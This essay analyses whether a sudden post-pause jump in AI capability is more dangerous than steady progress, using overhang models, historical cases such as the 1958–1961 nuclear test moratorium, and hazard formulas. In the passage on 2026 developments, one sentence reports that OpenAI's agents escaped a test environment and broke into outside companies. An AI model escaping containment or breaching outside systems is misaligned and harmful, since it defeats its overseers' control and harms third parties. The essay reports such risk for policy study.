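# Whether a sudden jump in AI capability after a pause is more dangerous than the same progress spread over time

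## The question and the paths it compares

A pause in AI development is a period in which the most capable AI models stop becoming more capable because of an agreement, a law or a developer's own decision. Supporters want a pause for safety, so that researchers have time to learn to control existing models and governments have time to write rules for stronger ones. A common objection, also made on safety grounds, is that progress may be faster after the pause. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the pause, and researchers would keep finding better ways to train models. Developers could then use all of these improvements at once when the pause ended, and a gain in capability that would otherwise have taken a year might take a few months. Whether such a jump would be more dangerous than the same gain made steadily is a question about the speed of progress, and it is easily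 confused with the question of whether to pause at all.

Both questions concern the frontier, the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached. A company that pauses alone can keep the frontier from advancing only if it is ahead, and only until a rival catches up.

### What builds up during a pause

The best-known pause proposal would have let much AI work continue. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It explicitly did not ask for a pause on AI development in general. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other research and products already on the market could continue, and suggested limiting the total computation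 in a training run as a workable substitute for limiting capability. Under such a rule, companies can still design faster chips and install more of them in data centres, and researchers can still refine their methods on smaller models.

An overhang is the stock of unused means of progress, such as chips or better training methods, that builds up while AI capability stands still. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Nora Belrose, 2023) estimates how much hardware could contribute. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI, doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a pause, better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. At the same rate, the gain over a nine-month pause would be about 23 percent. A large jump after such a short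 pause would therefore also require something else, such as a bigger stock of chips or better training methods.

Unused means also do not turn into capability by themselves. Catch-up is progress after a pause at faster than the old rate. It is full if capability reaches the level expected without a pause, and partial if it falls short. A post-pause jump is a large, rapid gain in capability produced by catch-up. *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 AI Impacts essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, describes two simplified models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and laboratories return to that curve once they are free to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause delays all later progress by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay somewhere between the two but did not know where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn by doing.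 A very large training run should go better for a team that completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that an overhang causes no burst while the restriction holds, and matters only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it.

### An older meaning of "overhang"

Earlier writing on AI usually used "hardware overhang" in a different sense. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is ready. The owners of the first such system could start a large number of copies almost immediately. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's essay guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and needs about eight to run. On those figures, the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies.

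This older overhang makes it possible to run a finished model cheaply. It doesn't require a pause, and it takes effect as soon as the model is complete. The overhang behind a post-pause jump makes it possible to build a stronger model once a restriction ends. A long pause could enlarge both, since developers could use the accumulated chips to train the next model and then run copies of it.

People still confuse the two meanings, and some use others. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short forum post, describes an informal poll of the writer's friends about what the term means. The most common answer was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post advises people to avoid the term or define it each time, and suggests that the best definition is how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That is close to what most people in the pause debate mean, although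 it leaves out unused training methods.

### From hardware overhang to pacing

The idea that later progress might be more sudden predates the debate about pauses. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises a talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman on whether hardware or software limits AI progress. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more machines. If the limit is a missing insight about software, chips will keep improving while researchers search for it, so once they find it they can immediately run the AI very fast or in many copies. On this argument, an early arrival suggests gradual growth and a late one suggests a sharp jump. Sandberg thought a sharp jump would be dangerous because societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the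 AI docile, and the advantage of coming first would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider readership. Bostrom modeled the rate at which machine intelligence grows as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He gave a hardware overhang as one reason to expect low recalcitrance once human-level software existed. Another was a content overhang, meaning existing material, such as the internet, that a new system could quickly absorb. He also thought an algorithm overhang, a supply of improvements designed in advance, was possible but less likely.

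In both of these accounts, AI comes late because nobody has found the right idea. The argument about pauses has the same structure, but a rule causes the delay. This difference matters because finding a single missing insight can put to use everything that accumulated while it was missing, whereas developers coming out of a pause already know how to train large models and lack only the practice of training still larger ones.

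In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied this reasoning to the company's own strategy. It described a gradual transition to AGI, which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, as better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to adapt. It also reported that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, in part because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, reconstructed the argument for this view as being that fast research now uses up the easy improvements, after which progress has to wait for computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. Alexander doubted that this plan would work, because giving up time now would have to yield time later, the later time would have to be much more valuable, and companies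 and governments would have to use it well. Alexander also observed that a developer who truly wanted gradual change would go slower, releasing one model and waiting until society and safety researchers had absorbed it before releasing the next.

The Future of Life Institute's letter followed in March 2023 and had 27,565 signatures by early May. It asked for changes to how AI is developed and regulated, as well as a six-month pause. Laboratories would spend the pause working on shared safety protocols under outside audit, and governments would set up new regulators and track large pools of computing power. The institute conceded that the government measures would take longer than six months.

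In one of the fullest replies, an essay published that September, Belrose doubted that real politics would produce anything so orderly. Governments would probably leave hardware research alone and might end the pause all at once, and capability would then rise rapidly and rather discontinuously. A gradual phase-out would reduce this problem but not remove it. Belrose also argued that research on alignment, the work of making AI systems try to do what their operators want, would stagnate if researchers had nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, and that development would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

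For some time after this, the idea of a general slowdown came mostly from outside the labs. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* then raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and by late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters about discussions with White House officials on the need to slow down. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. By September, Fortune (2026) was reporting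 that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that agents did much of the troubleshooting while people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most developed argument from a laboratory leader in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. In Amodei's view, current models provide a lot of this evidence, and an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei and Belrose agree that time is most useful when there are strong models to study. Pacing also differs from the policy Belrose attacked, because training would continue, only more slowly.

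### Five paths

A simple numerical example distinguishes these positions. Suppose the frontier is at capability level 0 in month 0, and people have reason to worry about level 12. The units are illustrative. They do not correspond to any benchmark, and the step from 11 to 12 may matter more or less than the step from 0 to 1.

| Path | Course | Level in month 12 | Reaches level 12 | Months between levels 9 and 12 |
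|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No pause, 1 unit a month | 12 | Month 12 | 3 |
| B | Nine months' halt, then 4 a month | 12 | Month 12 | 0.75 |
| C | Nine months' halt, then 2 a month | 6 | Month 15 | 1.5 |
| D | Nine months' halt, then 1 a month | 3 | Month 21 | 3 |
| E | No halt, 0.8 a month | 9.6 | Month 15 | 3.75 |

A and E are steady paths, meaning progress at a constant rate between a given start and end level. B is a full catch-up, in which three months of very fast progress bring the frontier to the same level as A. C is a partial catch-up. It reaches level 12 three months late and, at 2 units a month, would not catch up with an unpaused frontier until month 18. On D, progress simply resumes nine months behind, without a jump.

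Path A is more favorable to the no-pause case than the evidence from 2026 warrants. Amodei reports that progress has become drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build AI. Without a pause, real progress might therefore accelerate and pass quickly through the last few levels even with no overhang.

A fair test of whether a jump is worse than the same progress spread out compares paths with the same start, end level and arrival date that differ only in how the progress is distributed over time. B and A are such a pair for arrival in month 12, and C and E are one for month 15. E advances 0.8 units a month so that it covers 12 units in 15 months. Stein-Perlman posed the problem in the same form, comparing two years' worth of progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by the whole gain at once.

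Whether to pause is a different comparison, between B, C or D and path A. Which of the three belongs in it depends on how much catch-up occurs, and on C and D the date of arrival moves as well. Writing R for the risk of catastrophe on each path, the effect of a pause that leads to C splits into two parts:

R(C) − R(A) = [R(E) − R(A)] + [R(C) − R(E)]

The first bracket is the effect of reaching level 12 three months later at a steady pace. The second is the effect of squeezing the progress into the last six of those fifteen months. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay lowers the risk by three percentage points and the squeeze raises it by two. The jump is then harmful, but the pause still lowers the risk by one point overall. If the two numbers were swapped, the pause would raise the risk by one point. Path B has no delay in arrival to offset the squeeze, so anyone who thinks B is more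 dangerous than A must also think that a pause leading to B was a mistake. The objection doesn't apply to D, which has no jump.

Many disputes about pausing conflate the two comparisons. Belrose argues that discontinuous progress is dangerous and concludes that a pause would raise the risk. The premise is about C and E but the conclusion is about C and A, so the argument also depends on Belrose's separate claim that safety research would gain too little from the pause to make up for the overhang. Someone who rejects that claim can agree with Belrose about jumps and still want a pause. Supporters of pausing make the reverse mistake if they infer from the value of extra time that the burst at the end does not matter. Even if C is safer than A, E may be safer than C, since E reaches level 12 on the same date without the burst.

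Of the five paths, E also most resembles pacing, so the usual objection to a halt that ends in a jump tends to favour pacing over a halt. But chips and training methods can improve faster than developers use them on E too, so an overhang can build up during slow progress as well as during a halt. If the restraint collapsed halfway, developers could still move through the remaining levels quickly.

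## What makes capability catch up after a pause

Whether a pause ends in a jump, as on paths B and C, or in ordinary progress, as on path D, depends on how much lost ground developers can make up. Stein-Perlman's two simple models, from the AI Impacts essay, mark the extremes. Let f(t) be the capability that the frontier would reach at time t without a pause, and let T be the length of the pause. A return to the underlying curve soon brings capability back to f(t), and resumption at the old rate leaves it at f(t − T). Everything in between has the form

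capability at time t = f(t − (1 − c)T)

where c is the share of the pause that developers have recovered by then. Full catch-up means c = 1. Path C reaches level 12 three months late after a nine-month halt, so by that point c is two-thirds. The same number determines what a pause costs a leading laboratory that stops alone. With c near 1 it gets most of its lead back afterward, and with c near 0 it loses a month of lead for every month it waits.

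Stein-Perlman suggested a thought experiment for judging which model is closer to the truth. Suppose a laboratory in 2018 had trained a model with as much computation as GPT-4. If the result would have been almost as good as GPT-4, then capability depends mainly on computing power, and a laboratory coming out of a pause can catch up to the trend with one very large training run. If it would have been much worse, then much of GPT-4's capability came from the research of the intervening years, which a bigger run can't replace. It is also uncertain whether laboratories can turn a sudden increase in spending into capability. The money might efficiently buy larger runs and better models, or the benefit might fall to almost nothing once a run is much larger than any before it. Stein-Perlman again expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

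### Which inputs last through a pause

Chips are the input most likely to pile up. If a rule limits only the largest training runs, companies can earn money by running existing models on their new chips. When the rule ends, they could quickly switch those chips to training if they were already together in a suitable data centre. Otherwise the companies would have to build one first, and Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) lists a 15-month delay for building a new supercomputer. A broader ban would also slow improvements in chips, because chip makers would have less reason to improve their products if they lost AI customers. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, a more specialised kind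 of AI chip.

Training methods also accumulate during a pause if researchers are allowed to experiment on small models, but some of these methods would work less well than expected in the first large run afterward. Stein-Perlman noted that some improvements are possible only at large scale, or work best there, so researchers limited to small models would miss some of them and have to guess how well their other ideas scale. Stein-Perlman also doubted that a cap on the size of training runs would push extra effort into methods, because research staff do not switch easily between the two kinds of work. If the rule also forbids research on methods, they do not accumulate.

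Funding is less likely to last through a pause, because nobody sets money aside for AI until the pause is over. Revenue from existing products would continue, but investment depends on what investors expect from future ones. Heninger thinks even a temporary ban would signal that AI is not going to be the next big thing, and investors would reasonably suspect that the ban might not be temporary. Venture capital could leave quickly, though it might also return quickly.

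A recent stock market crash suggests that investors can change their minds about AI within weeks, whatever the cause. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) discusses the crash, which wiped out some $3 trillion in November 2026. Some people blamed fear of AI regulation after the US midterm elections, but MacCarthy and Klaus blame weak revenue. AI shares had been falling before the vote, and in October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Lower share prices make new data centres harder to finance, but existing ones remain.

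Staff leave more slowly than funding does, but they are harder to get back. Heninger expects that if people thought a ban would last more than a few years, students would choose other fields and working researchers would think about changing careers. In a pause of a few months, most teams would probably stay together, especially if they still had products and small models to work on. Even so, their experience of running very large training jobs would become outdated.

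AI systems that do AI research are a special case because, by definition, they don't improve during a pause. Stein-Perlman listed several ways in which AI progress feeds further progress: AI tools speed up research, revenue pays for larger runs, and stronger models attract investors and talented staff and help generate useful data. Frightening capabilities could slow progress by turning the public or governments against AI. Stein-Perlman judged that, on balance, the feedback speeds progress up. This makes full catch-up less realistic, because a laboratory that pauses goes without that feedback.

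Suppose, for illustration, that frontier AI capability advances one unit a month, with 0.6 units coming from better and more numerous chips and 0.4 from research that depends on steadily improving AI assistants. A nine-month pause stops the research but not the chip progress. When it ends, developers can quickly gain at most the 5.4 units the new chips make possible, which is 60 percent of the progress they missed. The other 3.6 units depend on research that has not been done. If chips contributed only 0.3 units a month and research 0.7, developers could quickly recover at most 30 percent.

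In the extreme case, the pace of progress depends only on how capable existing AI is. Then c = 0, and after the pause, capability follows the path it would have taken without one, T months later. Progress could still be extremely fast, because f might be accelerating, but the pause would not have made it any faster.

This argument works only if the pause stops the assistants from contributing. If the rule only forbids stronger models, developers could use their existing ones to work on new training methods throughout the pause. The assistants would not improve, but unused methods would accumulate faster than human researchers alone could produce them.

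### What the models predict

Riché's model is an attempt to work out which inputs matter most. It defines capability as a sum:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is spending on training, hardware efficiency is the computation that a dollar buys, and software efficiency is the capability that a unit of computation yields. Riché assumes that each has a fixed pool of possible improvement, which developers gradually use up, and calls what is left in a pool an overhang, whether or not there has been a pause. An explosive "takeoff" begins once capability crosses a fixed threshold, at which AI can do perhaps 90 percent of cognitive work. The speed of progress at that moment is the sum, across the three pools, of the amount left in each multiplied by the rate at which developers can use it.

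Because the threshold is fixed, developers who reach it with less software progress must have relied more on spending or better hardware. They then have more software improvements left to make, and Riché assumes that these are the largest and fastest remaining source of progress. Increasing spending or upgrading hardware takes time even during a takeoff. Larger training runs add to the effect because the computers that trained a model can then run many copies of it as researchers. Riché assumes that 100 times the investment allows ten times as many copies, which, because of diminishing returns, make software progress about three times as fast.

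Riché then compared a baseline with a scenario in which developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. Without the effect of the extra copies, the maximum speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of equivalent computing power a year. With that effect, it rose from 24 to 52. Riché describes the absolute numbers as much more illustrative than predictive.

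Neither scenario contains a pause, but Riché reasons that stopping software research would have a similar effect to spending faster on training, since both leave more software improvement unused at the threshold. The warning therefore applies to pauses that stop work on methods while spending and hardware continue. The Future of Life Institute's proposal was closer to the opposite, since it would limit large training runs while research on smaller models continued. By the model's logic, such a pause should leave less software improvement unused at the threshold and make the takeoff slower.

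The model's results also call for caution because Riché chose several parameters more or less arbitrarily, including some set so that takeoff would start around 2040. Riché also left out the time that human safety researchers lose when takeoff comes earlier. The model gives the maximum speed after AI has taken over most cognitive work, which might be long after a pause has ended. A reader objected that the investment pool is not fixed. Global spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so the gap between the largest training run and the largest possible one grows while developers wait. Riché agreed that this was worth correcting, and the correction would make delaying scaling look worse than it does in the original model.

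A more recent model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, deals with a much smaller interruption. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data, while research continues. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, so developers recover more than nine-tenths of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. The result makes sense if most progress comes from experiments and AI assistance that the pretraining delay doesn't interrupt. The same group's model gives a median delay of about two weeks for a rule that keeps new models out of AI research for their first 14 days, if the rule applies throughout the takeoff.

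But six weeks is too short for investors to lose faith or staff to change careers, and a real pause might cause both. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), attributes AI progress to two basic forces, the long-run improvement of chips and the growth of investment. Investment acts quickly but depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment, and would be hard to restart. In wolajacy's view, a pause would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and interest when only better chips would still drive AI progress.

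Wolajacy, who wants superintelligence to be built, opposes a pause because lost funding would make progress afterward too slow. That argument also counts against the fear of a jump, since an industry without funding is poorly placed to make one. Belrose opposes a pause for the opposite reason, that progress afterward would be too fast. They can't both be right about the same pause. A short pause with a credible end date seems more likely to preserve the money and the teams, and so to end in a burst of progress, while a long or open-ended one would give them time to disperse. Even after an AI winter, though, a single developer could advance the frontier. A government or a rich company could buy up existing data centres and train a much larger model without any general revival of investment.

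### Other technologies

Heninger looked for evidence in the history of technology. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress added 21 case studies, which mostly track the best performance achieved to date. Altogether, Heninger examined several hundred graphs.

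Heninger looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend, and tried to find out what had caused each pattern. A case counted as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the growth afterward. Heninger also thought of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

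None of the cases fully met this standard, but the land speed record came close. It rose fairly steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. By then, engineers had developed much better engines, including jet engines for military aircraft, which private buyers could not easily get until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-propelled car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast over the next two years. Progress then stopped again, so the record only partially caught up, ending just short of the trend Heninger had extrapolated from 1920 to 1940. The most expensive cars in this field cost tens of millions of dollars at most. Heninger suggests that with more money at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier and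 made progress smoother.

The graph that looked most like overhang was for the capacity of optical cables, but the technology itself caused that pause. Moving to a new generation of cable usually required one significant change, while the move from the third generation to the fourth required three at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as physicists exhausted one design and found another. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, was a better test in principle because industry in general improved during the ban, but Heninger found no usable data on the cost of producing alcohol before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

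A reader later proposed the US Navy as an example, since it built few large ships under the arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, then an enormous number during the Second World War. Heninger concluded that the tonnage figures were too unreliable to use. The war would also explain most of that construction even without an overhang.

Heninger suggests that examples are scarce because paused fields lose money, talent and demand for inputs, and because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year, and regulation is still tighter than it was before 1974. Heninger concludes that AI progress after a ban would be more likely to resume at a similar or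 slower rate than at a faster one, if the ban ended at all.

This is reasonable evidence that catch-up is not automatic, but it is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Only cases where something external interrupted progress while the inputs kept improving can test for catch-up, and Heninger does not say how many of the cases were like this. "None out of 156" is therefore not an estimate of how often such interruptions lead to catch-up. AI may also be unusual. A reader commenting at AI Impacts argued that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI might be limited by computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. The size of the price drop would depend partly on whether the pause reduced demand for chips.

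### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

Nuclear weapons testing offers a case with much higher stakes than the land speed record. The United States stopped testing after October 30, 1958, when it was about to begin negotiating a test ban, and the Soviet Union stopped after November 3. Neither tested again until September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of 45 explosions in 65 days, according to John Foster's foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Britain also observed the moratorium. France did not, and carried out its first test in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these yearly counts:

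| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

The Soviet Union made up the nuclear tests it had missed. It carried out 138 from 1959 through 1962, slightly more than the 136 it would have carried out in four years at its 1958 rate. The United States carried out 106 over the same period, fewer than the 128 it would have carried out at its 1957 rate or the 308 at its 1958 rate. The 1958 rates may be unusually high, because both countries had a reason to test as much as they could before the moratorium began.

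Foster describes the Soviet series as showing every sign of careful preparation, whereas the United States had dismantled most of the complex infrastructure for its tests in Nevada and the Pacific. Ogle's chapter on the moratorium traces the decline and end of Joint Task Force 7, the military organisation behind the Pacific tests. Foster calls the return to testing technically agonizing, operationally painful and very costly. All ten American tests in 1961 were underground, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. American atmospheric tests did not resume until 1962. Time's *The Atom* reported that President Kennedy had set them for late April, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. Political obstacles accounted for part of that delay.

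It is harder to tell whether the burst made up for the missed progress as well as the missed tests. When Kennedy announced the American tests, he argued that progress is limited without testing and that the arms race slows when all nuclear powers refrain from it, according to the transcript in Footage Farm's *1962 presidential speech president kennedy on disarmament and testing*. By that reasoning, both sides had lost some progress during the moratorium. But Kennedy also said that the Soviet tests had included novel designs and produced substantial gains, particularly in large weapons of low weight. Soviet designers had evidently kept working during the moratorium, and the tests let them find out which of their ideas were good.

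The Soviet Union caught up fully in the number of tests, but probably only partly in what it would have learned by testing without a pause. It set off 45 explosions in 65 days, or about one every day and a half, which was hardly enough time to study one result and redesign the next weapon in response. It must have worked out most of the designs in advance. Without the moratorium, a test in 1959 could have shaped a design for 1960, and the results of that could have shaped another for 1961, a sequence that can't fit into two months.

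Developers leaving an AI pause would be in a similar position. They could put many stored improvements into one large training run, but a series of runs that each build on the last would still take time. The comparison fits funding and staffing less well. Governments paid for nuclear weapons and had a military reason to keep their laboratories going, so a moratorium could not scare investors away. Private AI companies have no such protection, although governments might provide it if they came to see AI as a military race.

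## How the speed of progress enters the calculation of risk

Paths A and B both reach level 12 in month 12. Path A advances 1 unit a month, while path B halts for nine months and then advances 4 units a month. Any difference in risk must therefore come from how they spread the progress over the year. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of safety research, suppose that nobody learns anything about safety during those twelve months. This assumption is unrealistic and removes the main reason for pausing.

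### State hazard and step hazard

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during that time is 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the probability about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below H because only the first catastrophe counts, and the gap widens as H grows. When H is 1, the probability is 63 percent.

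Gan divides hazard into two kinds, following a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger from having AI of a given capability in the world. It grows with time, because the longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger from moving to a more capable AI whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day a climber spends high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

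Climbers might also be more likely to fall if they hurry. Gan assumes that step hazard in AI development depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. People who worry about a post-pause jump usually think that haste makes each step more dangerous. Comparing the two views requires a formula in which the effect of speed can be adjusted.

### The speed exponent

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, provide such a formula. They ask whether faster technological progress makes it more likely that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In slightly simplified notation, their hazard function is

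hazard = c × A^α × v^z × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, v is how fast it is rising, and c sets the overall scale. The exponent α determines whether later technologies are more dangerous than earlier ones. Safety policy is represented by x, which equals 1 if society takes no precautions and falls as society gives up more consumption for safety. β determines how strongly those sacrifices reduce the hazard.

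The speed exponent, z, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner write as zeta, determines how the hazard responds to speed. At z = 0, speed has no effect, and the formula describes pure state hazard. When z is above 0, the formula describes step hazard, which disappears when progress stops. They call this transition risk. Doubling the speed doubles the hazard per month at z = 1 and quadruples it at z = 2.

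Going faster also means spending less time on the way. To take account of both effects, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over months. A small advance dA takes a time of dA/v, so with no precautions (x = 1) the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ c A^α v^z dt = ∫ c A^α v^(z − 1) dA

Doubling the speed over some range of technology multiplies the hazard per month by 2^z and halves the number of months, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard for that range by 2^(z − 1). Acceleration therefore lowers the cumulative hazard if z is below 1, because the time saved outweighs the extra danger per month, and raises it if z is above 1. Doubling the speed reduces the cumulative hazard by 29 percent at z = 0.5 and doubles it at z = 2.

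At z = 1 the two effects cancel, so faster progress brings any disaster forward without making it more likely. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call his "Russian roulette" model. In the model, developing each new technology carries some chance of disaster, just as each pull of the trigger does, and six pulls in a minute are no more dangerous than six in a year.

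The value of z, the speed exponent, doesn't depend on the units used to measure capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that rewriting the formula in terms of percentage growth changes the part that depends on the level of technology but doesn't change z. This is useful for AI because there is no agreed unit of capability.

### Step hazard on the two paths

Path B has no step hazard during the nine-month pause. It then passes through every level from 0 to 12 at four times the speed of path A, so its cumulative step hazard is 4^(z − 1) times A's. This is true even if some levels are far more dangerous than others, because B passes through all of them four times as fast. A shorter pause would have a smaller effect. If developers paused for six months and caught up in the next six, the factor would be 2^(z − 1).

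A mathematical result called Jensen's inequality extends the comparison to every other way of spreading the progress over the year. For a function whose graph curves upward, such as squaring, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. Suppose the step hazard per month is k × v^z, with the same k at every level. Any path that covers 12 units in 12 months has an average speed of 1. If z is above 1, then v^z curves upward and

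average of v^z ≥ (average of v)^z = 1

A steady speed gives exactly 1, so the steady path has the lowest possible step hazard, and any unevenness adds to it. If z is between 0 and 1, the graph curves downward, which reverses the inequality and gives the steady path the highest step hazard. If z is 1, every path has the same total.

With k = 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the totals are as follows.

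| Speed exponent z | Path A, cumulative step hazard | Path A, probability | Path B, cumulative step hazard | Path B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 11.3% | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 11.3% | 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 11.3% | 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 | 38.1% |

Path A's total is the same in every row because its speed is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. Path B's step hazard can halve or quadruple, depending on the exponent.

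Partial catch-up has a milder effect. Path C covers its 12 units at 2 a month, and the matching steady path, E, covers them at 0.8 a month, so the cumulative step hazard on C is 2.5^(z − 1) times that on E. At z = 2, the hazard is 0.24 on C and 0.096 on E.

The steady path is no longer the best if some steps are more dangerous than others. Suppose k is 0.002 for the first six units and 0.018 for the last six, and z = 2. The steady path still has a total step hazard of 0.12. A path that covers the first six units in three months and the last six in nine has a total of 0.096, because it is slow where speed does the most harm. In general, when z is above 1, the path with the least step hazard keeps the hazard per month constant by slowing down as the steps become more dangerous. Fast progress through relatively safe levels can therefore be worthwhile if it leaves more time for the dangerous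 ones, but Path B leaves very little time for any of them.

### State hazard can favor the jump

State hazard depends on how long AI at each level of capability is in the world. Suppose the hazard per month is h times the capability level, with h constant. On path A, the level rises evenly from 0 to 12 over 12 months, averaging 6, so the cumulative state hazard is 12 × 6h = 72h. On path B, the level stays at 0 for nine months and then rises evenly to 12 over three months, so the cumulative state hazard is 3 × 6h = 18h. From month 12 onward, both paths have the same level and the same monthly state hazard.

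AI at level 0 is not harmless, but a constant hazard from existing models would add the same amount to both twelve-month paths, so it wouldn't change the comparison. The result also doesn't require hazard to be exactly proportional to capability. Path B is behind path A in capability at every moment before month 12, so its cumulative state hazard is lower as long as more capable AI is more dangerous to have around.

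The result would reverse if AI became safer to live with as it grew more capable, perhaps because stronger models were much better at defending against attacks. If state hazard were proportional to the remaining distance to level 12, path A would accumulate 72h and path B 126h. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this possibility. They say humanity may be in a "time of perils", when technology is advanced enough to destroy civilization but not yet to protect it.

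Their analysis of state hazard is easy to misapply to pauses. They find that if hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the cumulative hazard, or at worst leaves the long-run outcome unchanged, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. If progress stopped forever at a level with some hazard, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. The business blog 2PM concludes from this research, in *Strategy* (2026), that a pause merely increases the time society is exposed to danger. That doesn't follow for a temporary pause with full catch-up. Path B takes no longer than path A to reach level 12. It spends nine more months at the starting level and three-quarters of a month less on each of the twelve units above it. Whether this reduces the total risk depends on which levels are more dangerous.

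One path can therefore have the higher step hazard while the other has the higher state hazard. With k still at 0.01 and h at 0.001, the two hazards add up to 0.192 for path A, or a probability of 17.5 percent. For path B, they add up to 0.138 (12.9 percent) if z is 1 and 0.498 (39.2 percent) if z is 2. The two paths are equally risky when z is about 1.27, or about 1.85 if h is 0.005. When state hazard rises with capability, a speed exponent slightly above 1 is not enough to make the jump worse overall.

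### Why the exponent might be above 1

In slides for a January 2025 conference talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) gave building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of transition risk. They wrote that a speed exponent above 1 means running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another. There are several reasons to expect this to be true of AI.

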